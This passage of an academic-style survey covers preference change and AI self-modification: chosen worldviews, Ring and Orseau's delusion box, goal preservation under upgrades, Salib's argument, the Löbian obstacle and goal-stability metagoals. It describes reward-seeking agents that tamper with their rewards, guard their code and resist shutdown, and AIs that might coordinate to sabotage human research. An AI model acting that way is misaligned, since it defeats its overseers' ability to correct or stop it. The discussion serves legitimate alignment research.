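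Her earlier self would have accepted every step towards this outcome but rejected the outcome itself. The same was true of Gandhi's pills, but here von Weizsäcker regards the result as progress. He assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to standing still, even knowing that their wants will change along the way, as long as they don't expect to end up back where they started. He also describes entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have voted against but later come to prefer. His assumption is reasonable for shoppers, who rarely mind if habit changes their taste in coffee. Mahatma Armstrong would reject it because he would object to where the changes led, even if they never brought him back to where he started.

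A sequence that never cycles may still go on forever. In this model the person always prefers more of everything, so she stops only if her budget is limited. She stops when the goods she buys are the ones she would choose with the tastes those goods have given her.

### Choosing a worldview

The settled worker adjusts by habit, but in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people choose the worldview by which they will judge their experiences. When someone evaluates a future outcome, she gives some weight to how she sees it now and the rest to how she would see it by then. The more weight she gives to the future worldview, the more flexible her mindset. She would resemble the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues if she put all the weight on her present worldview, and their hedonistic agent if she put it all on the future one.

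Suppose one worldview rates job A at 10 and job B at 4, while another rates job A at 8 and job B at 12. A woman who holds the first worldview and works in job A values keeping both at 10. She could also adopt the second worldview and move to job B. If she gives the two worldviews equal weight, the change is worth 8 (half of 4 plus half of 12), so she stays as she is. If she gives her present worldview only a fifth of the weight, the change is worth 10.4, so she makes it, knowing that her old worldview rates job B at 4.

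People may also start with a mixture of the two worldviews. Bernheim and colleagues prove that if neither worldview makes people happier than the other in both jobs, a foresighted person whose choices depend only on her current worldview goes straight to one pure worldview and stays there. A threshold in her starting mixture determines which one. In the example with equal weights, anyone whose mixture is more than 60 per cent the first worldview settles on it, and anyone below that settles on the second. When there are many worldviews, one is sure to be a resting state if exactly one action is best under it, that action is valued more highly under it than under any other worldview, and the person holding it gives enough weight to her present view.

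A naive person, who wrongly expects each new worldview to be her last, may change several times. But she can't go in circles if she has finitely many actions to choose from and the worldview that rates an action highest also makes it her best choice. Each switch to a new action leads to a life that she will rate higher, once she is living it, than she rated the last one. In the special case where people are happiest with whatever they are used to, the simplest proof that habits can't go in circles uses a similar rising score. The restless worker can go in circles because her job changes her tastes for the worse. If she could choose her worldview, she would take job B, keep the view that rates it at 10, and not change again.

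The theory also covers a case close to sour grapes. If a person is barred from her favourite action for long enough, and knows how long the ban will last, she adopts the worldview that favours the alternative. She keeps that worldview after the ban ends, provided she could have settled on it without the ban. She can then refuse the action she used to prefer, even though she has learned nothing new about it. If the ban might end in any period, she may change in stages, returning to her old worldview if the ban ends early and keeping the new one if it ends late.

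### Pleasure and reward

In Homer's *Odyssey*, some sailors eat the lotus and lose all wish to go home. Even news from home would no longer move them. They weep and resist when Odysseus drags them back to the ships and ties them up. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong describes lotus-eaters as people who have followed hedonism to its logical conclusion.

The theory of chosen preferences shows how a clear-headed person could reach such a state. In an invented example, an ambitious worldview rates working at 6 and idling at 2, while an easygoing one rates working at 7 and idling at 9. She is happier with the easygoing view whatever she does. She starts out fully ambitious, gives equal weight to her present and future views, and counts each period half as much as the one before. The formula from Bernheim and colleagues then gives the following path.

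| Period | Share of the ambitious view | What she does | Value to her at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Works | 6 |
| 1 | 0.85 | Works | 6.07 |
| 2 | 0.72 | Works | 6.14 |
| 3 | 0.33 | Works | 6.33 |
| 4 and after | 0 | Idles | 5.5 |

She would like to stop at period 3, when she is still working and enjoys it more. But she can't bind her later self, who will keep changing until she is idle, and she rates idleness below never having changed. She starts changing anyway because the better periods come first and she heavily discounts the later ones.

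More generally, if one of two worldviews makes a person happier whatever she does, and she is foresighted and gives some weight to both her present and future views, she ends up holding the happier worldview completely. Giving more weight to her present view only slows this change. If she can also choose how inflexible her next self will be, she makes it as inflexible as possible whenever she moves to a mixture that still favours working. This protects a state she likes from her later selves, but it only delays the final change.

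In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what artificial agents would do if they could get the same kind of contentment from a machine. Their "delusion box" sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent replace anything it observes. They also considered a setting in which the world can rewrite the agent's code. Their agents are idealised and could not run on any real computer, and they present their conclusions as arguments rather than rigorous theorems.

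| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box | What it does when the world can rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Its reward signal | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum | Guards its code so that the reward continues |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest series that counts as success | Finds somewhere safe to use the box, or pursues the goal in the world |
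| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Shows itself something predictable | Guards its code, but makes prediction errors whenever it looks out for danger |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it all the time | Goes on learning, more cautiously |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists before it tries to use it. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, being two-thirds sure is enough. Its preferences never change, since it wanted a high reward signal before and has one now. Its earlier self would therefore fully accept the result, and only its designers would object. This makes the earlier self's approval a poor test of the result whenever the agent began with the wrong goal.

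The reward-seeking agent would still be dangerous once it was content, because it would have a strong reason to fight anyone who wanted to switch the box off. Ring and Orseau examine a case in which the world can replace the agent's code only with a simple program that always receives a reward of 0. The agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code. They expect the two agents to behave similarly in other cases too. They also suggest that a goal-seeking agent might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

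The agents differ in what they can still learn. The reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information, because it only has to falsify its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world. Ring and Orseau find these two closer to human drug users. An agent that can still perceive the world may also stop exploring parts of it. In one of their examples, whenever a survival-seeking agent takes a certain action, the world deletes the agent's code for one step. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became safe.

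An agent that values things in its model of the world, instead of its observations, would gain nothing by feeding itself false observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this design as the natural way to avoid self-delusion, provided the model is accurate. An agent with an inaccurate model might still harm itself by mistake, as a person might shoot himself after mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, but this is a much simpler failure than self-delusion.

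### Whether contentment is a good place to stop

Frankfurt gives the best reason for treating contentment as a good endpoint. A person makes no mistake by not pursuing every improvement she knows about, because if she always had to, she could never simply live by the preferences she has. Each revision also takes effort and may start a drift like Gandhi's. The settled worker who likes her job at 10 has no obvious reason to keep asking whether she ought to like something else.

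People in these states also think well of them. When the worker in the half-day example has finished moving, she rates her week higher than she rated her old one before she started. An observer who says she was better off before has to explain why her earlier tastes should outrank her present ones. Appealing to the earlier self isn't always convincing, as the case of the slave owner in 1750 shows.

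The objection is that approving of a state while in it is weak evidence that the state is good. The settled worker would rate either job at 10 if she had it, so her rating doesn't show that she is in the better one. A prisoner who has adapted to his cell may be sincerely content and still have lost a great deal. His contentment would be better evidence if he were still content with the cell after a month outside.

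Information is therefore a better test than approval alone. It favours Frankfurt's kind of satisfaction, which depends on a person's understanding of herself, over the lotus and most uses of the delusion box. But the test is hard to apply, because a contented agent has little reason to look for information that might disturb it. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would keep looking, and Ring and Orseau favoured the knowledge-seeking design partly because it can't satisfy itself with the box. The drawback is that nothing in its goal makes the agent care about anyone who gets hurt while it learns.

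### When nobody is left to object

An agent can also stop changing because it has lost the part of itself that would have objected. Unlike lotus-eaters, Armstrong's "mindless outsourcers" do not enjoy the outcome. They are uploads (human minds running on computers) under fierce competition, and the pressure to be efficient leads them to choose to destroy their own identities. Afterwards, he writes, there is no longer "anyone there" to change anything.

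The outsourcers' earlier selves might have agreed to the loss only because they would otherwise have been driven out by rivals who had already accepted it. A binding agreement with those rivals might have let them all keep their identities. New information wouldn't disturb the final state, because nobody would be there to understand it. Nobody would be there to defend the state either, so an outsider could in principle change it more easily than the reward-seeking agent's final state, though the lack of resistance wouldn't imply consent. Whatever the uploads had left running might still get in the way.

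Even without competition, any agent that can edit itself can reach a fixed point at once by deleting its wish to change, whatever its other preferences are. Sometimes it has a good reason to do so. The agent with an ideal of 0.4 wanted to stop at 0.65, but its successors kept going. It could prevent this by building a successor at 0.65 with no ideal, and would gain by doing so if the missing ideal had no drawbacks. Frankfurt's ban on contrived satisfaction would exclude this successor, even though the agent that built it would approve of it.

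An unwilling addict who can edit his own preferences can remove either his craving or his objection to it, and he will be at peace either way. He would choose to remove the craving. A dealer who could make the same edits would remove the objection, and the addict would have no complaint afterwards.

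## When becoming abler puts the goals at risk

The addict and the dealer would both know which preference they were removing. An agent that rewrites itself to become more capable may change its preferences without meaning to, and may not find out before a successor with different preferences is in charge. So it may prefer to stay as it is, even if it would gain a lot from being more capable.

A hypothetical agent has four possible levels of ability, worth 40, 70, 85 and 90 by its present goals. Each upgrade has a 0.9 probability of keeping those goals, and a successor that has lost them is worth 0.

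| Present level | Worth of the next upgrade | What the agent does | Probability above which upgrading pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | Upgrades | 0.57 |
| 70 | 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 | Upgrades | 0.82 |
| 85 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | Stays | 0.94 |

The agent would prefer to be at 90 with the same goals, but a gain of 5 doesn't justify a one-in-ten chance of losing 85. An upgrade is worthwhile only if the probability of keeping the goals is higher than the value of the present level divided by the value of the next. If that probability were 0.95, the agent would go on to 90, and if it were 0.8, the agent would stop at 70.

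This agent never wishes to change its preferences, yet it has only a 0.81 chance of reaching 85 with its original ones. If it loses them, it won't want them back, because the goal-preservation argument then applies to its new goals. Where the agent stops also depends on the size of the steps. It would take a single jump from 40 to 90 at the same risk, because the jump would be worth 81, even though an agent already at 85 refuses to move to 90.

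The result also depends on what a successor with other goals would do. If that successor were still worth 50 to the original agent, the last upgrade would be worth 81 + 5 = 86, and the agent would make it. If it were hostile and worth −200, the agent would stop at 70.

### Salib's argument

The usual case for expecting danger from AI makes three claims: any level of ability can go with any goal, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek resources and protect itself, and giving an AI the goals one intends is hard. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts all three and points out that they also apply when the maker of the abler AI is itself an AI. His argument has three premises:

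1. An AI that could improve itself would have reason to fear an abler successor.
2. AIs that recognise this danger are likelier to arise than AIs that don't.
3. AIs that want to avoid self-improvement could resist it together.

He concludes that AIs are somewhat unlikely to improve themselves even once they can. He also predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

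For the first premise, Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that considers building a better one. It could give the successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores an AI during training. But if that formula counts only the clips that the AI itself makes, the copy will count only the successor's clips, and the two will compete for metal. The AI could instead use one shared formula to score them both. This may still fail, because training can teach an AI to value something that was only correlated with a high score. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, while the second may discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting. The second AI would then be an improvement according to the formula, but a very bad outcome for the first AI, which cares about bending.

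Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up one key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. The experiment shows that a learned goal can differ from the one in the formula, but not how often an AI's goals would differ from those of a successor it had carefully designed.

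Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which the strong can take everything from the weak. His paperclip AI can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would use all its resources to gain more power and return none for making paperclips, so the first leaves it off. This amounts to setting the probability of keeping the goals at 0, so no gain in ability could make up for the risk. Unlike Gans, Salib doesn't assume that an AI can improve itself only through specialists, or that it can never align a successor.

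Salib's second premise depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning an improved version. An AI that improves itself on purpose must already understand that it has goals and that a more capable agent might pursue them in unexpected ways. Salib thinks this is nearly all it needs to recognise the risk, so recognition should come first. He expects alignment to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a more capable AI than to build one that also has the right goals. The AI would therefore pause between learning how to improve itself and learning how to do it safely.

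However, an agent that recognises the risk may still judge it small enough to accept. The agent at 40 in the upgrade example understands the danger and upgrades twice. At that level it would refuse only if the chance of losing its goals were above 43 per cent. Salib's premise therefore holds only if the risk is high or the gains are small, and only for agents that care about keeping their goals, which the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does not. Even if only a few of many AIs were indifferent to their future goals, those few might be the first to improve themselves.

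Many people expect the opposite. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. It adds that an AI might not change itself in ways people would like. Salib accepts that ability is useful, but the reason given here leaves out the risk that self-improvement poses to the AI's own goals.

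In a small trial described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), acting as an ordinary user, asked a current AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from that one general instruction, and when he asked for a better model, it tried all kinds of improvements. The trial is weak evidence against Salib, because the new model was far less able than the AI that trained it and could hardly threaten it. Also, a human decided that the work should go ahead, while Salib's prediction is about what AIs would choose. Salib warns that people could push AI past the human level themselves.

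### Improvements that seem safe

Some improvements, such as running the same program on faster hardware or making a million exact copies of the agent, don't appear to change the agent's goals at all. With a 0.99 probability of keeping its goals, the agent at 85 would move to 90, since 0.99 × 90 is 89.1, which is more than 85.

Salib answers that a copy whose goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend" is a competitor, and that training tends to produce such goals because it usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended. He suggests that a human mind running on a very fast computer might come to want different things because its problems and opportunities would be so different. He admits that faster hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, though the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people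 might notice.

The reply about copies is stronger than the reply about speed. A person who thinks a thousand times faster may grow impatient with slow company, but that doesn't show that she would lose the goals she sped up to pursue. An exact copy also poses no threat to an agent that cares about the total number of paperclips, whoever makes them. Salib's argument therefore applies best to new training, which changes the parameters that encode the goals.

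An agent might also monitor its goals during an upgrade and stop when they begin to drift. It would have to anticipate the drift, since a successor whose goals had drifted wouldn't want to change them back. In a forum version of the paper, Salib doubts that an agent could do this without understanding its own parameters in detail.

### Solving the problem first

In the upgrade example, a method that made the last upgrade certain to keep the goals would be worth up to 5 to the agent at 85, and one that raised the probability only to 0.95 would be worth 0.5. So the agent has a reason to study the problem, and Salib expects a pause rather than a permanent stop. He thinks people would have a fair chance of solving alignment during that pause, since an AI of human ability would find it about as hard as they do. This argument is less convincing for an AI with short, explicitly written goals, because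 it would have much less to copy correctly than people do.

Testing a successor before running it may not be enough. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. A gate here is a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. For any gate, they construct an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then does badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

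A gate can avoid accepting bad updates by requiring a proof, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, but Moser and colleagues show that it will then miss infinitely many good ones. In practice, testers use a time limit and a finite list of candidates. This removes the paradox, but the guarantee covers only behavior within the limit. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each successor solves one more of them within the time limit but loses the ability to solve one of the slow ones. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

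In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. They found that an agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement.

### When others may go first

The agent that stopped at 85 had no rivals. If a more capable rival would reduce the value of staying as it is from 85 to 75, the last upgrade would be worth making. Salib's third premise is meant to answer this problem. He suggests that AIs could show one another their code, that exact copies could infer one another's plans, and that very few AIs would need to coordinate at first. They might even sabotage human research to stop people from building more capable AIs. But he concedes that agreement could break down if people kept producing new AIs able to improve themselves.

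How much competition matters depends on the payoffs. Conitzer models two parties, such as companies or countries, that each decide whether to start a self-improving AI. Starting one is worth 1 to the party that does it and causes expected damage *r* to both.

| Damage *r* | If both start one | Each party gets if both start | Starter and other party get if one starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
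| 0.25 | Damage doubles | 0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 | Both start and both gain |
| 0.75 | Damage doubles | −0.5 | 0.25 and −0.75 | Both start and both lose |
| 1.5 | Damage doubles | −2 | −0.5 and −1.5 | Neither starts |
| 1.5 | Damage stays the same | −0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | Both start, or neither does |

If neither party starts, each gets 0. When the damage doubles, competition leads both parties to start and regret it only if *r* is between 0.5 and 1. If *r* is above 1, each party does better by not starting, whatever the other does.

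In the last row the danger is something like the end of humanity, which a second AI can't make worse. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well light some too, though both would be better off if neither did. He suggests that people could end up with the worse outcome out of habit, having always pushed ahead with weaker AI. His players are human, but the payoffs would be the same for two AIs. This case suits Salib's argument best, because the AIs would only need to assure each other that neither will start. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

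### Trusting a successor by proof

An agent might build only successors that it can prove will serve its goals. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described why this is hard even if the successor has the same goal and reasons in the same way. They studied *tiling* agents, which approve of successors with the same design as their own, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work them out, it wouldn't need an abler successor. The Alignment Forum entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers had good reason to believe it was trying to win, based on their knowledge of how it searched through possible games rather than on its exact moves. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason reliably in this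 way about far more intelligent versions of itself.

Let *T* be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The agent and its successor each take an action only after proving in *T* that it achieves the goal. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

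The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. It would also have to prove the second line in *T*, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb prevents this. According to the theorem, whenever *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" for some statement *S*, *T* also proves *S*.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*". If *T* proved *L*, it would also prove that it proves *L*, and would therefore prove *S*. This reasoning can be formalized in *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*". Now assume that *T* also proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*". Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*", which is *L*. Since *T* proves *L*, it also proves *S*, by the first step.

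Now let *S* be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove that all its proofs are correct, it could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent *T* can therefore prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement. Because of this limit, called the *Löbian obstacle*, the agent could approve the successor's actions only by proving for itself that each one works, which is what it wanted to avoid.

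A stronger theory avoids the obstacle for one step. Let *T*₁ be *T* with the added axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can trust a successor that uses *T*, but that successor can't trust one that also uses *T*. An agent that starts with a hundred such additions can have a chain of a hundred successors, each using a weaker theory than the one before. The last can't justify a further successor by this argument, so it stops, even though it has the same goals as the first agent and would gain from more ability.

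Agents that trusted one another without limit could fail in a different way, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care which day it happens. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. Each later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

### What later work has repaired

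If the number of successors is fixed, the descending chain already works, because the first agent can start with enough additions. Another approach is to check each change when it arrives. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that people can establish properties even of systems that rewrite themselves, if every self-modification has to come with a proof. A checker that sees the actual proof doesn't need to trust all future proofs in advance, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it. But the checker must remain in control, and someone has to state beforehand which properties matter.

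A third approach replaces proof with probability. *Logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. In the long run it comes to trust its own later probabilities, which *T* could not do with its own proofs. But this long-run result doesn't establish how far an agent should trust the next successor it builds. *Tiling Agents*, an online reference page, lists a 2018 post on why tiling is hard for logical inductors and a 2024 call for collaborators by the researcher Abram Demski.

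These repairs also mostly concern successors that reason much as their makers do. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent wants its successor to learn things the agent doesn't know and use skills it doesn't have, so the successor can't just be a faster copy. The upgrade example suggests that an agent can still act sensibly without proof, as people do when they hire someone cleverer than themselves. Good evidence may be enough for two or three upgrades, but an agent that plans thousands needs to be nearly certain about each, because the risks add up.

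### When a better picture of the world leaves the goal undefined

A successor might inherit the goal exactly and still be unable to apply it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its *ontology*, its model of what the world contains. Suppose the agent knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model. Its old utility function does not give a value to anything the new model describes.

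De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, then value it by applying the old utility function to those states. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five places.

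A program searches for the translation that makes the two models agree best. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should work in the other direction, and both models should predict that the agent will see the same things. The table below gives approximate values from the best of ten runs of the search. Its last column applies the same translation to an agent that had wanted to stand in the third of the four places.

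| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The second goes to the fourth place, which is now next to the right-hand end, as the third place used to be. It could just as reasonably have counted from the left and stayed in the third. Its old preferences don't determine which to choose, because when it had them, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right-hand end.

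de Blanc presents his method as a first attempt, which works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computing for large ones. The search also settled on different translations in different runs, so he had to pick the best. An agent could avoid the problem by having a goal about its own observations, whose possible forms don't change when its model does. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate what it observes, as Ring and Orseau's agents do with the delusion box.

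He suggests instead that designers give the agent, before switching it on, a rule for translating its goal into every model it might come to believe. Adopting a new model would then change the agent's beliefs but not its goal, as with the assistant whose fixed goal was to serve whichever drink the user preferred. But the designers would still have to choose the rule. If they gave one copy of the second agent de Blanc's translation and told another to count from the left, the two copies would stand in different places, though each would have kept its goal according to its own rule.

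## Whether copying errors grow or shrink

An agent may know exactly what its successor should want and still build one that wants something slightly different. Nobody approved this change, unlike the ones Gandhi's pills make, and the successor will make copies of its own. How much the mistake matters depends on whether later rewrites make it larger or smaller.

Suppose an agent's weight on other people's welfare should be 0.30, but a copying mistake makes it 0.40, an error of 0.10. The table shows how that error changes when each rewrite multiplies it by 1.2 and when each multiplies it by 0.8.

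| Rewrites | Error if each multiplies it by 1.2 | Error if each multiplies it by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.026 |
| 7 | 0.358 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.017 |
| 9 | 0.516 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.011 |

After ten rewrites the weight is about 0.92 in one case and 0.31 in the other.

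An update rule is a *contraction* if it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If d(*x*, *y*) is the distance between two sets of preferences, there must be some number *c* below 1 such that, for every *x* and *y*,

d(next(*x*), next(*y*)) ≤ *c* × d(*x*, *y*).

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and an agent that keeps applying the rule approaches it from any starting point. The halving rule is a contraction with *c* = 0.5. The identity and mirror rules leave distances unchanged. The squaring rule takes 0.9 and 1 to 0.81 and 1, which nearly doubles the gap.

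The error in the right-hand column shrinks towards zero only because 0.30 is the fixed point. Under the halving rule, an agent that started at 0.30 would end at 0.4 with or without copying errors, so it would lose its starting preference along with the errors. A rule that erases copying errors also erases the starting preferences, unless the agent started at the fixed point. The identity rule keeps both the starting preferences and the errors. An expected utility maximiser left at 0.40 by a faulty rewrite will protect 0.40 as carefully as its predecessor protected 0.30.

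Each rewrite may also add a new error. If the new error is at most 0.01 and each rewrite shrinks old errors to 0.8 of their size, the added errors never total more than 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 0.05. If old errors keep their size, the errors from a hundred rewrites could add up to 1, the whole length of the scale. If each rewrite multiplies old errors by 1.2, a single error of 0.01 could grow that large in 26 rewrites.

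### Imperfect choices and imperfect knowledge

The goal-preservation theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the same model, in which the agent acts and picks its next policy at every step, but made the agent slightly imperfect. They found that the outcome depends on the kind of imperfection.

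An agent *optimises imperfectly* if it may choose any plan whose expected utility is within a small amount ε of the best. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the most an agent can get is 10. If ε is 0.1, the agent may choose any plan worth at least 9.9.

Tětek and colleagues construct a plan that exploits this slack. The agent has a useful action that earns 1 and a useless one that earns 0. Each policy hands over to the next, and with these numbers they take the useful action for 44 steps and the useless one forever after. At step 1, everything after step 44 is worth only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.097, so the agent may accept the plan. At step 45, the policy then in charge will earn nothing out of a possible 10.

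In general, the agent at step 1 discounts a loss of δ at step *t* to γ^(*t*−1) × δ, and may overlook it if the result is no more than ε. The loss at step *t* can therefore grow exponentially with *t*, as ε/γ^(*t*−1), until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). A perfect optimiser has an ε of 0 and would not overlook even 0.097, which is why Everitt and colleagues found no deterioration.

Other agents choose perfectly but with imperfect knowledge. Their utility function may differ slightly from the one their designers intended, their beliefs about the world may be slightly wrong, or they may discount the future too heavily. The table shows the most that some of these agents can lose from a given step onwards, out of a possible 10.

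| Agent | From step 1 | From step 21 | From step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts plans up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 | 0.82 | 10 |
| Scores each step up to 0.01 too high or too low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Has probabilities that are up to 0.01 wrong | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The sizes of the three errors aren't comparable, so only the pattern along each row matters. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function rejects every successor that would do worse by that function, so it passes on its mistake at the original size, as under the identity rule. The same holds for wrong beliefs, excessive discounting and any mixture of the three. If the agent also optimises imperfectly, the loss can grow again.

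A small expected loss can come from a disaster in an unlikely event as well as one in the distant future. With the same numbers, suppose the agent has a 0.01 chance of making a certain observation at the first step. If a successor behaves uselessly forever after that observation, and perfectly otherwise, the agent's expected loss is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The agent may accept this successor despite the 1 in 100 chance of losing nearly everything.

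These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do so badly. An agent with a slack of 0.1 has many acceptable plans, and most are much less perverse than working for 44 steps and then stopping. The model also lets the agent make any rewrite at any time, with nobody to correct it. And the collapse happens only if successors have lower standards than the first agent. If the policy in charge at step 45 also had to choose a plan within 0.1 of the best, judged from step 45, it could lose no more than 0.1. Designers could therefore aim for an agent that reliably passes on its standard of choice, which would avoid the exponential loss.

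Someone who cared as little about the future as the agent does would not object to the outcome at step 45. But designers may use a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computing. Less discounting slows the decline. With γ at 0.99, a slack of 0.1 can't lead to total loss before about step 690. In Tětek and colleagues' model, an agent that knew about its own slack would not necessarily be more reluctant to rewrite itself, because it would reason about that knowledge with the same slack.

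### Goals about how goals may change

A designer could try to build the contraction in. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving an AI a second-order preference, which he calls a *metagoal*, about how its other goals may change. If G(*t*) stands for the AI's goals at time *t*, the simplest metagoal tells the AI to make sure that after each interval of length *N*

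d(G(*t* + *N*), G(*t*)) < *c* × d(G(*t*), G(*t* − *N*)), with *c* below 1.

Each change must be less than a fixed fraction, *c*, of the one before. If the first change is 0.10 and *c* is 0.8, the second is less than 0.08, the third is less than 0.064, and all the changes together total less than 0.50. The goals settle, but possibly almost half the scale away from where they began.

Goertzel describes the whole system, including its goals and memory, by a probability distribution over its possible states. He argues that the metagoal makes the step from one period's distribution to the next a contraction on average, so the system approaches a single stable pattern wherever it starts. Because chance keeps disturbing the goals, he expects small, continuing fluctuations and not a complete stop, similar to the limit of 0.05 in the earlier example.

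Goertzel's argument has a gap, because the metagoal limits how far each AI's goals move but doesn't require them to move towards the same place. Suppose two AIs have goals at 0.3 and 0.7, and each changes its goals a little less every time. Both obey the metagoal, but their goals may never get closer together, whereas a contraction would have to bring them closer. Goertzel offers his proofs only as sketches, and this step needs a further assumption about the direction of the changes.

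In the simplest version, the AI can change its goals but not the metagoal. Like Omohundro, Goertzel doubts that part of an advanced AI could be kept unchangeable, and he adds that the AI might persuade or bribe others to alter that part. He therefore describes versions in which the AI may also revise the metagoal, and even its measure of distance, as long as those revisions shrink too. The AI uses the old measure to calculate how far the new one has moved.

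Goertzel also proposes metagoals for moderated change. The AI estimates how much its goals could plausibly vary over a period and brings that amount closer to a target. This limits how fast the goals change but not how far, since goals that moved steadily by 0.01 per period could cross the whole scale in a hundred periods. He suggests a hybrid that allows moderate change when conditions look safe and returns to stability when they are too uncertain.

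For some of these metagoals, he relies on Schauder's theorem, which extends a result by L. E. J. Brouwer. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point for any continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded region without holes or dents into itself. However, an agent may never reach a fixed point by applying the rule. Under the mirror rule, for example, an agent that starts at 0.3 never reaches the fixed point at 0.5. The AI would have to search for a stable state and jump to it, which Goertzel thinks suits systems with enough computing power to simulate many variants of themselves.

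Goertzel lists several ways in which the contraction could fail:

- The AI spends too little effort on the metagoal.
- Noise pushes the goals apart faster than the metagoal steadies them, or a rare event moves them a long way at once.
- The measure of distance leaves out something important.
- A small difference in the AI's state causes a sudden jump.
- The AI has several stable states and moves between them.
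- Later modifications weaken the metagoal itself.

A weakened metagoal of goal stability is especially hard to repair, because an AI that no longer cares much about keeping its goals stable has little reason to restore the metagoal.

### Values that go missing

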